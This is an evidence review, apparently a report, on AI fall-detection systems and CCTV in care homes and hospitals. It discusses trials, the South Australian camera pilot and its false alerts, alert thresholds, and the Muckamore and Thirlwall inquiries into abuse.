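*Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026), a controlled but non-randomised study from Basel, compared ceiling radar with a pressure mat on the floor beside the bed. All 119 patients had delirium, a sudden state of confusion, and went to whichever type of room was free. Relatives gave consent for them. Patients had 11.5 falls while leaving bed per 1,000 patient-days with radar and 22.6 with the mat. Nurses also got fewer alerts with radar and spent less time responding to them.

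This is the best result for AI monitoring so far, and the researchers took unusual care to verify falls with thermal images. But the rates work out at roughly 12 falls with the radar and 17 with the mat, on one ward whose staff had helped to develop the radar. Every patient was monitored, so the study cannot show that radar is better than no monitoring. The mat is nearly a centimetre thick, and the researchers say that patients may stumble on it, so part of the difference could come from falls the mat caused.

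Most studies of AI cameras in hospitals have used existing records. In one, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (2026), monitored patients did not have significantly fewer injuries from falls. Falls are rare enough that a proper test needs many patients. In the protocol for a Swedish observational study, *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals* (2026), the calculated sample size is 1,839 patients at each measurement point.

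There is even less evidence for locating devices. *The use of global positional satellite location in dementia* describes a study of whether a randomised trial was feasible. In eight months, local social-care services offered GPS to only 20 people, 14 of whom agreed to be referred to the researchers. *Feasibility and effects of using location-tracking devices to individuals living with dementia* (Kim, Hwang and Hwang, 2025) still describes knowledge of the devices' effectiveness as limited.

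### Detecting a fall and preventing one

Alarms that work may still not reduce falls, partly because an unsteady person can stand up and fall within seconds. In an earlier observational study that Pu and colleagues cite, nurses who were not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to respond, and 52% of alerts were false. In HFM Magazine's *Bed alarms fail to reduce patient falls*, Shorr attributed his own result to nurses having learned to ignore many of the alarms, and said that by the time one sounded the patient might already be on the floor.

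An alert can prevent a fall only if it comes early, a carer is close by, and the carer's response helps. Better software can make alerts earlier and reduce false ones, but it doesn't add carers and can't help where there is no sensor. In Basel, 41% of all falls happened outside the area covered by the bed sensors, in places such as bathrooms, corridors and the dining area.

*Robots in Nursing Homes* describes a planned robot that would talk to residents who start getting up by themselves and ask them to wait for a carer. This might well prevent falls, but it would do so by persuading residents to stay where they are, and they could wait a long time on a short-staffed night.

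Detecting falls is a more modest aim than preventing them, and a more achievable one. It can shorten the time a person spends on the floor, perhaps unable to reach a call bell, and bring treatment sooner for a broken hip or a head injury. That is a large benefit for someone who would otherwise lie there until the next round, but counting falls does not measure it. A trial that only counts falls may even make detection look harmful, because staff discover falls that nobody would have recorded. None of the trials described here reported how long people lay on the floor, so they did not test the most plausible benefit of fall detection.

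### Fewer falls without sensors

Action Falls, originally called the Guide to Action for Care Homes, is a programme for removing the causes of falls. A falls specialist trains everyone who works in the home, including cooks and gardeners, for an hour. Staff then go through a checklist of risks with each resident and act on what they find, for example by improving the lighting, requesting a medicine review, or offering more appealing drinks to a dehydrated resident.

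Logan, Horne and colleagues (2021), in *Multifactorial falls prevention programme compared with usual care in UK care homes*, randomised 84 homes with 1,657 participating residents, 39 homes to the programme and 45 to usual care. In months four to six, residents fell 6.0 times per 1,000 resident-days in the programme homes and 10.4 times in the usual-care homes. ARC East Midlands cites this 43% reduction in *Reducing falls in care homes* to promote the programme. The programme cost about £108 more per resident than usual care, or £191 for each fall prevented.

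The programme homes had fewer falls before the trial began, and adjusting for this lowers the headline reduction to 37%. After six months the difference was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because deaths had shrunk the sample or staff enthusiasm had worn off. The share of residents who fell at least once was also not significantly lower (26.5% against 30.3%), which suggests that much of the gain came from fewer repeat falls. The staff who recorded the falls knew which group their home was in. Homes that would not appoint a "falls champion" could not take part, so the results may overstate what an average home would achieve.

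Even so, the evidence that Action Falls prevents falls is much stronger than any the monitoring trials have produced. Nobody has compared the two directly by randomising care homes to Action Falls or radar, and a home could use both. Staff on the programme assess each resident and look for patterns in her falls, and a sensor's record might help them do it. But on present evidence, a manager who wants fewer falls and has money for only one of the two should start with the training.

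### What the trials did not measure

Most of these trials measured very little of what residents might gain or lose besides safety, so they provide little basis for weighing safety against freedom.

| Trial | Restraint | Autonomy or activity | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues: telecare at home | None reported | Time before entering care | None reported |
| Gaugler and colleagues: sensors at home | None reported | None reported | Caregivers' comments only |
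| Shorr and colleagues: promoting bed alarms | No significant difference | None reported | None reported |
| Pu and colleagues: withdrawing alarms | About 1% of patients throughout | None reported | None reported |
| Eichenbrenner and colleagues: radar or mat | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Logan and colleagues: Action Falls | None reported | Activity and dependency, no difference | None reported |

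Promoting alarms did not reduce the use of restraints in Shorr's hospital, and withdrawing alarms did not increase it in Melbourne, where staff hardly used restraints anyway. Neither trial tested a ward that deliberately replaced restraints or locked doors with sensors, which is where one would expect monitoring to let staff give up these stricter measures.

The trials produced almost no evidence on privacy. Gaugler's team asked people with dementia every six months whether they still agreed to the sensors, and removed the system if they did not. The team removed the sensors early from eight homes, either because the person no longer agreed or because the caregiver asked. One caregiver said that the person she looked after had come to resent the sensors and asked why anyone needed to know how often they went to the bathroom. No trial quantified this kind of objection, so anyone who calculates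 costs and benefits from these trials will implicitly count it as zero.

The missing data on movement also make the fall counts harder to interpret. Residents may fall less because they are steadier, or because they have stopped getting up. Logan and colleagues checked, and found that residents in the Action Falls homes were as active as those in the other homes. The bed-alarm trials did not check this, although *Alarm with care*, the protocol for an American trial of reducing alarms on 30 hospital units, lists restricted mobility among the harms that alarms do to patients. The Basel study did not report how much its patients walked either, so the radar may have prevented some falls by prompting nurses to stop patients from walking.

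## Pilots of AI cameras and fall sensors in care homes

Most of the evidence on AI fall detection in care homes comes from pilots, because there have been so few randomised trials. In a pilot, a home installs the equipment and someone records what happens, usually without a comparison group. This makes pilots poor evidence on whether residents fall less, but they can show how many alerts staff receive and how staff respond.

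### The South Australian pilot

South Australia's health department, SA Health, tested AI cameras at two state-run sites from March 2021 to March 2022. The sites were Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service, and the aged care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital. According to InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022), the pilot followed a scandal in 2015, when a daughter's hidden camera exposed abuse by a carer at an Adelaide nursing home.

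Planning for South Australia's aged-care CCTV trial went badly. Frank Pangallo, a member of the state parliament who had campaigned for bedroom cameras, said that the first supplier had pulled out over fears for its intellectual property and that a plan for at least five homes had shrunk to two (South Australian Hansard, *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*, 2022). The government's written reply in Hansard put the final cost at A$839,564, or about A$14,700 for each of the 57 residents.

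A local company fitted cameras and microphones in common areas and bedrooms. The software looked for falls, calls for help, screams, and a category first labelled "violence" and later "assist". When it found a match, it texted an independent off-site monitoring centre, which telephoned the home, and a carer went to look. The operators at the centre did not view any footage, according to Alalouff in *AI video surveillance care home trial produced too many false alarms*, so they could not catch the software's mistakes before passing them on.

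The system saved the 90 seconds before each event and the five minutes after it, and kept the recordings for seven years after an initial 60 days, as an audit trail for every alert. If it did this for false alerts too, those recordings alone would total about 1,300 hours, some showing residents being washed or helped to the toilet in their bedrooms.

Residents could choose whether the devices in their bedrooms were on and could change their minds at any time, SEN News reported. If a resident could not consent, a guardian or substitute decision maker could do so for them, according to an SA Health statement in Australian Seniors News. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reported that 41 of the 57 residents or their guardians agreed.

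The 16 rooms without consent are a good sign if, as Slater (2022) argues in *The Use of Surveillance and Monitoring Technology in Aged Care*, a submission for the older people's organisation COTA SA, some refusals show that a home takes consent seriously. But residents had this choice only for bedrooms. COTA SA, which had supported the pilot, wants recording to require consent in common areas too, since residents who refuse a bedroom camera still have to eat there.

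### Twelve thousand alerts

SA Health hired the consultancy PwC to evaluate the pilot. PwC found that staff could not verify more than 12,000 of the year's alerts as true events. SA Health and the two sites had expected about ten false alerts a day, and iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms* reports that they got roughly three times as many.

Many of these alerts came when carers dropped to one knee beside a resident, as they often do, and the software took this for a fall. PwC called this posture the "knights position". In October 2021 the pilot introduced a separate "sit-fall" alert that was supposed to recognise crouching, but the number of false alerts jumped. The software also mistook objects, such as a coat over a chair, for people until the supplier patched it. The microphones were too sensitive for a noisy building.

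The supplier turned down the microphones, added cameras to cover blind spots and sent people to act out movements for the software to learn from. These changes helped raise the share of real events that the system detected at the sites from less than 2% between July and December 2021 to 22% between January and March 2022. It still missed almost four out of five events in its best three months, so staff could not take the absence of an alert as a sign that everyone was well.

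The errors affected some residents more than others. Residents were more likely to set off the system if they moved about a lot in their rooms, called out often and loudly, or had cluttered rooms. A carer's body could also hide a resident from the camera. A restless resident might therefore get visits she didn't need, while a quiet one might slide to the floor unnoticed.

By the final months, staff could no longer respond to every alert, and at least once they ignored an alert for a real fall. Staff told evaluators that answering false alerts took time from care and from giving out medicines. The "violence" alerts made them uncomfortable, since a false one implied that a carer was being abusive. The pilot had to add a way to pause the system. Some employees who joined after the pilot started did not know the system was running.

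Residents minded the false alerts much less. PwC found that they were generally unconcerned and that some found the extra attention comforting. A lonely person may welcome even a needless visit, which critics often assume is an intrusion.

PwC found no evidence that the system had made care at the two sites better or worse. The pilot was unlikely to produce such evidence, because it covered two small sites, had no comparison group and used a system that missed most events. PwC did not assess the technology's capabilities, and it warned that the pilot might have underestimated the time needed to train the software for a care home. Unanswered alerts could not be verified, so the count of 12,000 false alerts may include a few real ones from the last months.

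### Two governments read the same evaluation

Chris Picton, the state health minister, called the pilot "botched" and the number of false alerts completely unacceptable. He compared the staff's position to the story of the boy who cried wolf. The federal health department had helped pay for the pilot. In HR Career's *Aged care AI slammed*, the department's spokesperson pointed to "a broad degree of acceptance" among the residents, families and staff who took part, and said the false alerts had put nobody in danger.

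Both had reasons to read the evaluation as they did, since Picton's predecessors from the rival Liberal party had started the pilot and the federal department was defending its own spending. Penny Pratt, the Liberal spokesperson on ageing, argued that attending to some residents too often was still better than doing nothing.

The department was right about acceptance, but only among people who had agreed to take part. Its claim about danger is weaker. A single false alert endangers nobody, but thirty a day can delay a resident's medicine and lead staff to stop responding. Without the cameras, there would have been no alert for the fall that staff ignored, so that resident may have been no worse off than before. She would have been worse off if staff had checked on her less often because they trusted the system, or if a false alert had kept them elsewhere.

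The *Review into technology and closed-circuit television in aged care* (2022) by Dementia Australia, a national charity, accepts cameras case by case but opposes a broad programme. The charity cites the same evaluation as suggesting that video surveillance "may disrupt care delivery". The staff's complaints support this reading, though PwC's overall finding on quality was neutral. The system is still on the walls at both sites but is switched off.

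### Why most fall alerts are false

A much better system than the supplier's would have had a similar problem. Falls are rare and movements that resemble them are common, so even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

Suppose, for example, that a home has 50 residents who together fall 75 times a year. Each resident also makes 40 movements a day that look a little like a fall, such as dropping into a chair or bending to pick up a slipper. The software detects 95% of falls and mistakes 1% of the fall-like movements for falls. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any particular home or product.

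The home then has 50 × 40 × 365 = 730,000 other movements a year. Misreading 1% of them produces 7,300 false alerts, or 20 a day. Detecting 95% of 75 falls produces about 71 true alerts. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

71 ÷ (71 + 7,300) ≈ 1%.

A manager who reads in a brochure that the software is "95% accurate" may expect 95 out of 100 alerts to be real, when in this example only one is. Detecting every fall would hardly help, because it would add only four true alerts a year. What matters is how often the software misreads ordinary movements:

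| Other movements misread | False alerts a year | True alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,300 | 71 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 730 | 71 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 73 | 71 | 49% |

For half the alerts to be real, the software could misread only about one movement in 10,000.

Changing the other assumptions makes less difference. If residents fell about four times a year, as residents with dementia did in a study that SafelyYou's researchers cite, this home would have about 205 falls a year. At a 1% error rate, fewer than 3% of the alerts would then be real. The example also has fewer false alerts than the South Australian pilot, with 0.4 per resident per day against nearly 0.6 in the pilot, where noises and kneeling staff also triggered false alerts.

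Laboratory tests cannot establish an error rate this low. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a 2026 review, describes a wearable prototype that correctly classified 35 acted falls and 70 other actions. Even with no errors in those 70 actions, the device could still misread about 4% of movements. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need to record about 30,000 ordinary movements without an error. Residents of the home in the example make that many in 15 days, so a supplier could run the test in a real home.

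Tests on healthy young people are misleading too. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports that worn sensors raised no false alarms in nearly 29 hours with five young adults. When nine care home residents wore them, the sensors detected the one real fall in 214 hours but raised ten false alarms. At that rate, staff would get about 56 false alarms a day if 50 residents wore the sensors around the clock.

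Sensors have lower nuisance rates when the event they look for is common. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* reports a nuisance rate of only 32% on a hospital ward, with about one alarm per patient every three days. But this sensor detected patients getting out of bed, which happened roughly fifty times as often as the falls in the example, so a manager cannot infer that a fall detector will be equally reliable.

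### What before-and-after studies found

The Californian company SafelyYou makes cameras that detect falls in bedrooms and let staff watch the footage afterwards. Three studies cover the system from an early pilot to live alerts, and people with a financial interest in the company co-wrote all of them.

*Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review* (Bayen, Jacquemot and colleagues, 2017) describes a three-month pilot in one dementia care home. Cameras recorded the common areas and 10 of the 40 bedrooms but sent no live alerts. Researchers picked out the falls and made the clips available to the home's director. For seven weeks managers hardly looked at the footage. Then a camera recorded a resident lying on the floor for almost three hours before anyone helped him. The researchers told the managers, who began to review other falls, moved furniture and had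 staff check high-risk residents every hour at night instead of every two hours.

Falls in the home dropped from an average of 12 a month in the first two months to 2 in the third. This drop is based on a single month. One woman accounted for 10 of the 16 filmed falls, and staff put her in a wheelchair at some point during the study, which may explain part of the drop. The cameras also showed three falls that staff had not known about, including one with a head injury, and this finding does not depend on a comparison group.

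A larger study by Bayen, Nickels and colleagues (2021), *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection*, tested live alerts with 66 residents of six homes over ten months. At first staff did not regularly see the footage. Then they reviewed it weekly, and in the last four months they got a phone call whenever the software detected someone on the floor. The average time a resident spent on the floor dropped from 43 minutes to 14. In the first period, 8 of 26 falls left a resident on the floor for more than an hour, compared with none of 141 falls in the last period.

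This difference in time on the floor is the best evidence that AI cameras do something important for residents. The randomised trials did not measure it, and most of the residents here could not get up alone. The first period was short, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the alerts. The median wait for a carer fell from 7.6 minutes to 2.4 when staff started weekly reviews, before live alerts began, and was 2.8 minutes once they did. Staff may have checked on residents more often once they knew managers could time them. The alerts probably did more to prevent the rare, very long waits.

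Bayen and colleagues also did not report how often the phone rang because of a false alarm. The software counted someone as on the floor if any part of their body except their feet touched the floor, even a knee, and it did not distinguish between people. It seems a kneeling carer could therefore have set it off, as happened in South Australia.

*Real-Time Video Detection of Falls in Dementia Care Facility* (Xiong, Bayen and colleagues, 2019) looked at what happened after a fall, comparing 55 residents whose families had agreed to cameras with the other residents of six homes over three months. When staff find a resident with dementia on the floor and cannot tell whether she hit her head, they often call an ambulance to be safe. Footage can show that she lowered herself gently, and spare her a frightening night in an emergency department. The US National Institutes of Health part-funded this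 small study, and all nine researchers owned stock or stock options in SafelyYou.

The headline 80% cut in emergency department visits is misleading because it compares 7 visits in the camera group with 36 in the other group, which had 138 people and many more falls. Per fall, visits were about 66% lower with cameras, and ambulance calls were about 56% lower, not the published 75%. These differences are still large, but the homes did not assign residents to the two groups at random, and families who choose a camera may also be more willing to keep a resident out of hospital. The six homes appear to be the same as in the study of time on the floor, and the dates overlap, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation.

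Newer systems try to warn staff before a fall happens. Emory Healthcare (2025), a hospital group in Georgia, US, announced that it would install lidar sensors and virtual nursing equipment from the company VirtuSense in eight units, and expand if the results were good. According to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026), one pilot unit then recorded fewer falls and injuries, and Emory extended the system to five more hospitals. VirtuSense's founder, Deepak Gaddipati, estimates that the sensor can detect signs that some patients are about to get up, 30 to 60 seconds before they do. The system then tells the patient that help is coming and alerts a nurse.

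If that estimate is right, it is a real improvement on an alarm that sounds when the patient is already standing. But nurses in the older study that Pu and colleagues cite took 65 seconds on average to arrive, so even a minute's warning may not be enough on a busy ward. Emory's nursing and digital teams evaluated the project themselves as quality improvement, and they changed nurses' routines at the same time. Health Data Management points out that this design cannot separate the sensor's effect from that of the new routines, and it reports no fall rates.

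*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 systematic review, found nine detection-system studies that counted falls, and only one showed a significant benefit. The review concluded that current evidence does not confirm that these systems reduce falls or injuries.

Uncontrolled pilots cannot show whether better detection changes the number of falls, however many companies run. A home that installs cameras usually also trains its staff, gets new attention from managers and chooses the residents who fall most, and any of these could change the number. Hospitals and suppliers also have little reason to publish failed pilots. South Australia is unusual in having paid for an outside evaluation and released it.

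### Who sets the threshold

The alert threshold affects how much work staff do and how much risk residents face. Suppose the manager in the earlier example makes the software stricter, so that it misreads half as many movements but detects only 80% of falls. This spares staff and residents 3,650 unnecessary visits a year, but the software misses 11 more falls, and some of the residents who fall will lie on the floor until the next round.

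Making a fall sensor less sensitive reduces false alerts but misses more falls, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is a good exchange. A night carer with 25 residents might welcome it, while a daughter whose mother once lay on the floor until morning probably would not. The manager has to consider the home's liability, and the supplier may prefer a sensitive setting because a missed fall looks worse than a false alert. In South Australia, management told staff that ten false alerts a day were acceptable, though the people who would have to answer them might have chosen a different number.

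Staff who cannot change the setting can still stop responding to alerts, which is how alert fatigue develops. If only 1% of alerts are real, a carer answers about a hundred false ones for every fall. Each time she finishes washing someone before she goes to look, nothing bad happens, so she learns that waiting is safe. Eventually she waits during a real fall, because waiting was sensible almost every time before and she cannot tell that this alert is different.

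When carers get used to ignoring alerts, the home loses much of the protection it paid for, without anyone having decided to give it up. The log will record that a carer did not respond, but it may not record who chose the setting that sent her twenty false alerts a day. *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, a literature review, lists fatigue and habituation among the barriers to preventing falls with alarms. Ignoring alerts could do more harm on a psychiatric ward, where an alert may concern a patient's breathing.

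A sensitive setting also disturbs residents. Nurses interviewed by Considine and colleagues on a hospital ward described disturbed sleep as a major problem with fall alarms, and one said that "everyone else has to hear the noise". Sending a silent alert to a phone avoids the noise, but someone still opens the resident's door to check. In the example, the average resident would get a needless visit every two or three days.

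Li Zheming is marketing director of a Chinese company whose platform serves more than 3,000 care institutions. In 新华网's *AI智能设备重构养老机构照护体系* (2026), he said that some devices often give false warnings, and that dealing with these only adds to the workload. He blamed developers who had not studied how care homes operate. Since he sells such systems, he has little reason to exaggerate their faults.

Better software could help everyone by catching as many falls with fewer false alerts. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* proposes combining fixed rules with a language model that takes the context into account. A care robot described by 新华网 asks a person who seems to have fallen whether she needs help, and calls for assistance if she does not answer within ten seconds. This gives her some say over whether anyone comes, although a resident with dementia or a head injury may say she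 is fine when she is not.

A home could also let residents choose how sensitive the system is. Some might accept slower help in exchange for undisturbed nights, while others, frightened by an earlier fall, might want someone to come at every doubtful movement. Residents in South Australia could have the devices in their bedrooms on or off, but there was no setting for those who wanted help after a fall and fewer interruptions.

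## Cameras against abuse: prosecutions, inquiries and compulsory CCTV

Cameras are easier to justify than fall sensors, especially where residents cannot speak for themselves. Prosecutors can still use footage of abuse to convict a carer years later, whereas a fall alert is of little use unless somebody comes quickly.

Abuse in care tends to have few witnesses. The victim may be unable to speak, or she may have dementia and nobody believes her. Her family may see a bruise and be told that she bumped into a door. Other carers may be afraid to report a colleague, and inspectors mostly see staff who know they are being watched. A recording overcomes these obstacles because even a hostile manager will find it hard to dismiss.

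### Muckamore Abbey Hospital

Almost all the patients at Muckamore Abbey Hospital, near Belfast, had severe learning disabilities or autism, and most could not speak. Over the years, relatives noticed grip marks, black eyes and broken bones. According to the Muckamore Abbey Hospital Inquiry's *Chair's Address* (2026), staff very often attributed such injuries to self-harm or to other patients, and investigations were often inconclusive for lack of supporting evidence. Northern Ireland's care regulator, the Regulation and Quality Improvement Authority (RQIA), found several problems at the hospital but never detected the abuse.

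The Belfast Health and Social Care Trust, which ran the hospital, had cameras on the wards. Glynn Brown, the father of a patient, asked why he could not see footage of an incident involving his son, and was told that the cameras had never been switched on. In fact they had been recording for six months without staff knowing, and had captured 300,000 hours of footage (File on 4 Investigates, *Hospital abuse caught on camera*, 2025). In August 2017 the Trust checked the footage after a report that a staff member had struck a patient, and found that incident and others that nobody had reported.

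BBC News' *Watching the hospital abuse caught on camera* reports that 1,500 crimes were recorded on one ward. Someone who had reviewed the footage described staff kicking patients, dragging them along corridors by their legs, and snatching comfort blankets to provoke a struggle that would end in restraint. By June 2026, police had reported 124 hospital workers to prosecutors, who had decided to prosecute 58 of them. Police submitted the first file in April 2020, according to 4ni's *PSNI Accepts Muckamore Inquiry Findings And Vows To Strengthen Case Review* (2026), and the criminal proceedings continue.

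The Trust held this footage, and its own adult protection officers reviewed it. The inquiry found that these officers had poor support and no sensible procedures, and that many of the hospital's staff reviled them. Detectives asked how the Trust was reviewing the footage. According to PSNI (2024), the Police Service of Northern Ireland's evidence to the inquiry, the man they spoke to said there were gaps, and he could not say with complete confidence that anyone had watched all the footage from the psychiatric intensive care unit between March and September 2017.

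The inquiry concluded that the hospital remained unsafe for a significant period after the abuse came to light. The Trust had suspended so many staff that it had to bring in replacements, mostly agency workers without specific training in learning disability.

Some of the warning signs were visible without cameras. Violence between patients and the use of seclusion, in which staff shut a patient away alone, both increased from 2011, and managers attributed the rise in reported violence to better reporting. A critic of cameras could fairly argue that the hospital needed better managers more than it needed more data, since it had ignored its own figures. But the footage could show who had kicked whom, which the figures could not.

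The recordings also affected whom people believed. A solicitor for several families said people had told them for years that they were exaggerating, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Profound and deeply troubling' failures in care of vulnerable people at hospital*. The inquiry then heard 88 witnesses describe what had happened to them or their relatives, sometimes many years earlier. It excused vague dates because so many accounts were alike. This counts against the prediction that records displace testimony. But the Trust did not accept that this testimony deserved as much weight as its own records, and the inquiry's chair said that without the footage there might have been no inquiry.

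### A camera that belongs to the family

Glynn Brown had to ask the Trust for footage. In the Adelaide case that led to the South Australian pilot, the daughter who exposed the abuse owned the hidden camera, so the nursing home could not withhold or delete her recordings. Her single camera also produced far less footage to watch than there was at Muckamore.

Relatives who install a camera have a strong reason to watch the footage, but this protects only residents who have such relatives. A hidden camera also intrudes on the resident's privacy. It may film her while carers wash and change her, and neither she nor honest carers and visitors can object to a camera they do not know about. Even if the family finds nothing wrong, it has still filmed weeks of her private life. Installing the camera openly avoids some of these problems, and several American states have laws on in-room cameras.

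### Proving abuse and preventing it

A conviction comes too late to protect the victim, so it matters a great deal whether cameras also deter abuse. The Muckamore case does not show whether they do, because staff there thought the cameras were off.

RQIA commissioned three researchers at Queen's University Belfast to review the international evidence on whether CCTV in care homes is effective. Their report, *A Review of the International Evidence* (Davidson, McCartan and Best, 2020), is a rapid evidence assessment, which is faster and less exhaustive than a full review. Paul Farmer is operations director of Care Protect, a company that provides camera monitoring in care homes and hospitals. In *Submission to the Committee for Health* (2025), he calls the review balanced but says that it rests on a narrow evidence base, that many of the studies lack long-term data, and that residents, families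 and staff are underrepresented. Given his company's business, Farmer had good reason to quote any proof in the review that cameras prevent abuse, but he quotes none.

Indirect evidence from other settings is not encouraging. The National Elf Service's *All eyes on the ward* summarises a review of surveillance technology in mental health settings. Seven studies in the review looked at clinical outcomes, incidents or aggression, and five found no significant effect, good or bad, on at least one of these. These studies provide little evidence about abuse by staff. BBC News' *Can CCTV really stop children being abused in nurseries?* describes the deaths of two children, Genevieve and Noah, in nurseries that already had cameras. The footage later helped to bring the perpetrators to justice. These deaths show that cameras do not always deter abuse, but nobody can count the assaults that cameras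 have deterred.

Known cases are a skewed sample, because exposed abuse makes the news while abuse that cameras deter or move elsewhere goes unrecorded. Suppose carers in a group of homes commit 100 abusive acts a year, of which 5 come to light. After the homes install cameras, carers commit 50 acts, of which 20 come to light, so recorded abuse has quadrupled although actual abuse has halved. Suppose instead that carers still commit 100 acts but move most of them into the bathrooms, where there are no cameras, and only 3 come to light. The homes would report an improvement even though residents were no safer.

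Famous cases can make cameras look better than they are, because nobody hears about the homes where a camera missed the abuse or where nobody looked. They can also understate what cameras achieve, because they leave out any abuse that cameras prevent.

### Compulsory cameras

South Korea made CCTV compulsory in long-term care facilities in 2023. A mandate reaches homes that would never install cameras voluntarily, which probably include some of the worst. It also spares families from having to ask for a camera, which would imply that they distrust the staff.

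The number of abuse cases detected since then cannot show by itself whether the mandate works, because it could rise or fall in either case. A better test would compare a measure that does not depend on footage, such as unexplained fractures among residents arriving at hospital, before and after the cameras were installed.

Northern Ireland has moved more slowly. Part 4 of its Adult Protection Bill would regulate CCTV in certain care establishments. The bill passed its second stage in June 2025 and then paused until the Muckamore inquiry reported, according to Savage in *Stormont health minister vows ‘laser focus’ after Muckamore abuse report*. Mike Nesbitt, then the health minister, said afterwards that CCTV was something "we're going to have to work through".

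The inquiry recommended that every facility consider CCTV and consult families about it, but not that CCTV be compulsory. It would allow cameras in private areas only when they are in the person's best interests, and it said that oversight and analysis of footage should take place outside the setting that records it. Given what happened at Muckamore, this last condition seems the most important.

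Care Protect has lobbied for changes to the bill. Farmer wants clause 43 to have RQIA regulate outside companies that review footage. He also wants clause 44 to rule out blanket bans on cameras in private spaces, so that each decision rests on individual assessment and formal consent. Under a third proposal, in homes that opt in, RQIA would oversee a seven-day monitoring period after admission, followed by a review. This proposal deserves some scepticism, because many new residents are at their most disoriented in the first week, and a camera already running when someone moves in is harder to refuse than one that staff propose later for a stated reason.

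### A supplier's case for independent review

Footage that only a manager can see gives residents little protection if the manager does not want to know about abuse. Care Protect, a company, has people from outside the home review the footage. In September 2025 it had cameras at 21 British sites, mostly dementia care units. Its reviewers, who have backgrounds in nursing, social work and related professions, never watch live. They look at recordings after an incident or allegation and check a small sample every day. If a home does not deal with their concerns, they can report them to the regulator.

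The bedroom cameras stay off until the resident consents or the home completes a formal best-interests decision, and the bathrooms have none. Consent can exclude particular care activities or parts of the room. The system deletes most recordings after 30 days.

Farmer cites results from two dementia units as evidence that this works. In a 24-bed unit in England, reviewers sampled 90 minutes of footage a day from March to November 2023 and reported 303 incidents, eight of which involved harm. The monthly average fell from 54 in the first three months to 20 in the last three. In a 22-bed unit in Northern Ireland, the average fell from about 13 to 6 over nine months, and no incident involved harm. He concludes that such systems could have prevented the failures at Muckamore.

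These figures cannot support that conclusion. Neither unit had a comparison group, and the company's own employees decided what counted as an incident. Most of the reports concerned near misses and training needs, such as staff moving a resident poorly, so the decline may well reflect better technique. The audits also left out the reviews that followed allegations and unexplained injuries, where abuse would be most likely to be found.

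All eight incidents involving harm happened in private spaces. Reviewers watched these spaces for twice as long as communal ones, so they would have found more incidents there, but they also reported nearly three times as many per hour in private spaces. If this is typical, cameras that cover only corridors and lounges miss much of what goes wrong.

The sampling limits the intrusion, but it also limits what reviewers can find. In private spaces they check 0.35% of a resident's time, or about five minutes a day. Suppose a carer briefly abuses a resident once a week. If reviewers chose their five minutes at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the year's 52 incidents would be

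1 − 0.9965⁵² ≈ 17%.

If reviewers chose only from the two hours a day when a carer was in the room, each incident would have about a 4% chance of being in the sample, and the chance of seeing at least one in a year would rise to about 89%. Care Protect aims its checks at risky care tasks, so its real chances probably lie between the earlier estimates and these. A home that pays for independent review should ask how the reviewers choose which minutes to watch.

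### Cameras over hospital cots

Newborn babies, like most of Muckamore's patients, cannot report what happens to them. The Thirlwall Inquiry examined events at the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, where Lucy Letby worked as a neonatal nurse before she was convicted of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder others. Its *Recommendations*, published in September 2026, begin with a call for a camera for every cot and incubator in every neonatal unit, with live video that parents can watch remotely at any time. The inquiry recommends that NHS England set out a plan for this by 31 March 2027. It also recommends CCTV wherever hospitals store insulin, with recordings kept for at least 28 days, until access to the insulin requires biometric data such as a fingerprint.

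The cot cameras would let parents, instead of managers, watch, which is a bigger shift of power than most schemes in care homes involve. But the recommendation mentions only live video, not recording, so parents would have to be watching at the right moment. They would also have to recognise harm, and someone without medical training may not be able to tell a dangerous injection from a routine one.

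On the day the report came out, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* (2026) announced urgent work on plans for CCTV in neonatal settings, including "cot cams", to improve safety and reassure parents. A full government response is to follow.

*What if Lucy Letby never killed a baby?* (2026), an opinion article in The Irish Times, raises the possibility that there were no crimes and argues that only good healthcare and better resources will make babies safe. The inquiry did not examine the convictions. Cameras might have been valuable whether or not there were crimes, since footage could have supported a nurse's account as easily as contradicted it. Private Eye, which has also questioned the evidence against Letby, suggested that hospital cameras might also detect assaults on staff.

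Doctors at the hospital raised the possibility of deliberate harm early, and managers did not act, which complicates the case for cameras. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026), the health secretary quoted the inquiry's view that "suspicion is enough" to require safeguarding action. The inquiry also found that earlier action would have saved some of the babies. Cameras might have strengthened the doctors' case, but they could also give managers a new excuse to wait if managers come to expect footage before taking a suspicion seriously.

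### Dignity, duty and spread

Researchers drew three objections to cameras in residents' rooms from the first survey of American care facilities on the subject. The objections apply even when a camera is there for a good reason.

One objection to bedroom cameras is that they threaten residents' dignity. A camera may record a resident naked, incontinent or distressed. If she shares the room, as most American nursing-home residents did when the researchers were writing, it can film her roommate too. Supporters reply that abuse is a far worse indignity. That is true for a resident who is being abused, but most of the people filmed will not be victims, and all of them lose some privacy. The reply is much stronger as a reason to film a resident who has unexplained injuries and cannot say how she got them than as a reason to film everyone.

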